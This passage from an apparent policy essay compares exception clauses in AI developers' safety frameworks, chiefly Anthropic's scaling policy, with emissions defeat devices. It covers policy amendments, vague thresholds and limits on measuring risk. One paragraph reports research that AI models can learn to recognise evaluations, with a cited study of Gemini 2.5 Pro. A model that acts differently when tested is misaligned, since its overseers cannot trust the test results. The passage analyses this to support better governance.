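### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers have less reason than carmakers to stretch an exception clause, because they can amend their own policies, while carmakers could not amend the 2007 regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026, that the company had always been able to revise its policy. It had also said from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. He acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that the promise was more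 binding.

An AI company can also loosen its own commitments through small amendments, whereas a carmaker could not relax an emissions limit it had missed. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and the new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Some of its tests had not been designed to show the safety margin that the policy required, and Anthropic wrote in the new version that current methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Anthropic reported these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. It also had a fair argument that rushing tests makes them worse.

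Limits on exceptions therefore need to come with limits on amendments. A developer could promise to give three months' notice before weakening a rule and to keep the old rule for any model already in training. Anthropic's board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Legislation could go further, and lawmakers can work from the text of developers' frameworks, which GovAI notes served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

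AI risk also has no measure comparable to a car's NOx emissions in milligrams per kilometre. Anyone with the right equipment can measure those emissions and compare them with the limit, even if they then argue about why they are high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the risk indicators in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy were mostly qualitative and not directly measurable.

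Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to define a threshold precisely. It is met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. If models normally become 9 times more capable in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, doubling the rate would make them 9 × 9 = 81 times more capable in that time. Someone still has to estimate the normal rate and decide how much of the change is due to AI. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI is speeding up research but other factors cancel out the gain. It admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

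AI models may make measurement even harder. A car detects an emissions test only if engineers program it to, but Ferrara argues that AI models can learn during training to recognise evaluations without anyone intending it. Ferrara cites a 2025 study in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling evaluations from ordinary use, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. If a developer uses good test results to justify a weaker safeguard, those results may be misleading even if the developer is honest.

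People can measure how much a developer uses an exception even without a way to measure risk. A log can record that 43% of conversations went unscreened, although nobody can say how much danger that added.

The English ruling suggests that limiting exceptions is not enough if the main rule is narrow. The manufacturers won mainly because Cockerill defined a defeat device narrowly, so most of their software never needed the exception. AI developers can likewise word their main promises so that they need no exception. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do as a company from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, so it needs no exception to depart from them.

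The imaginary developer could do this too. Suppose it promised to "maintain appropriate screening" rather than to screen every conversation. It could then turn the screening off every weekday afternoon, call that appropriate for the level of demand, and never invoke the exception. The policy would still include the strict trigger, the ten-hour cap and the outside reviewer, but they would never apply, and the log would have no entries.
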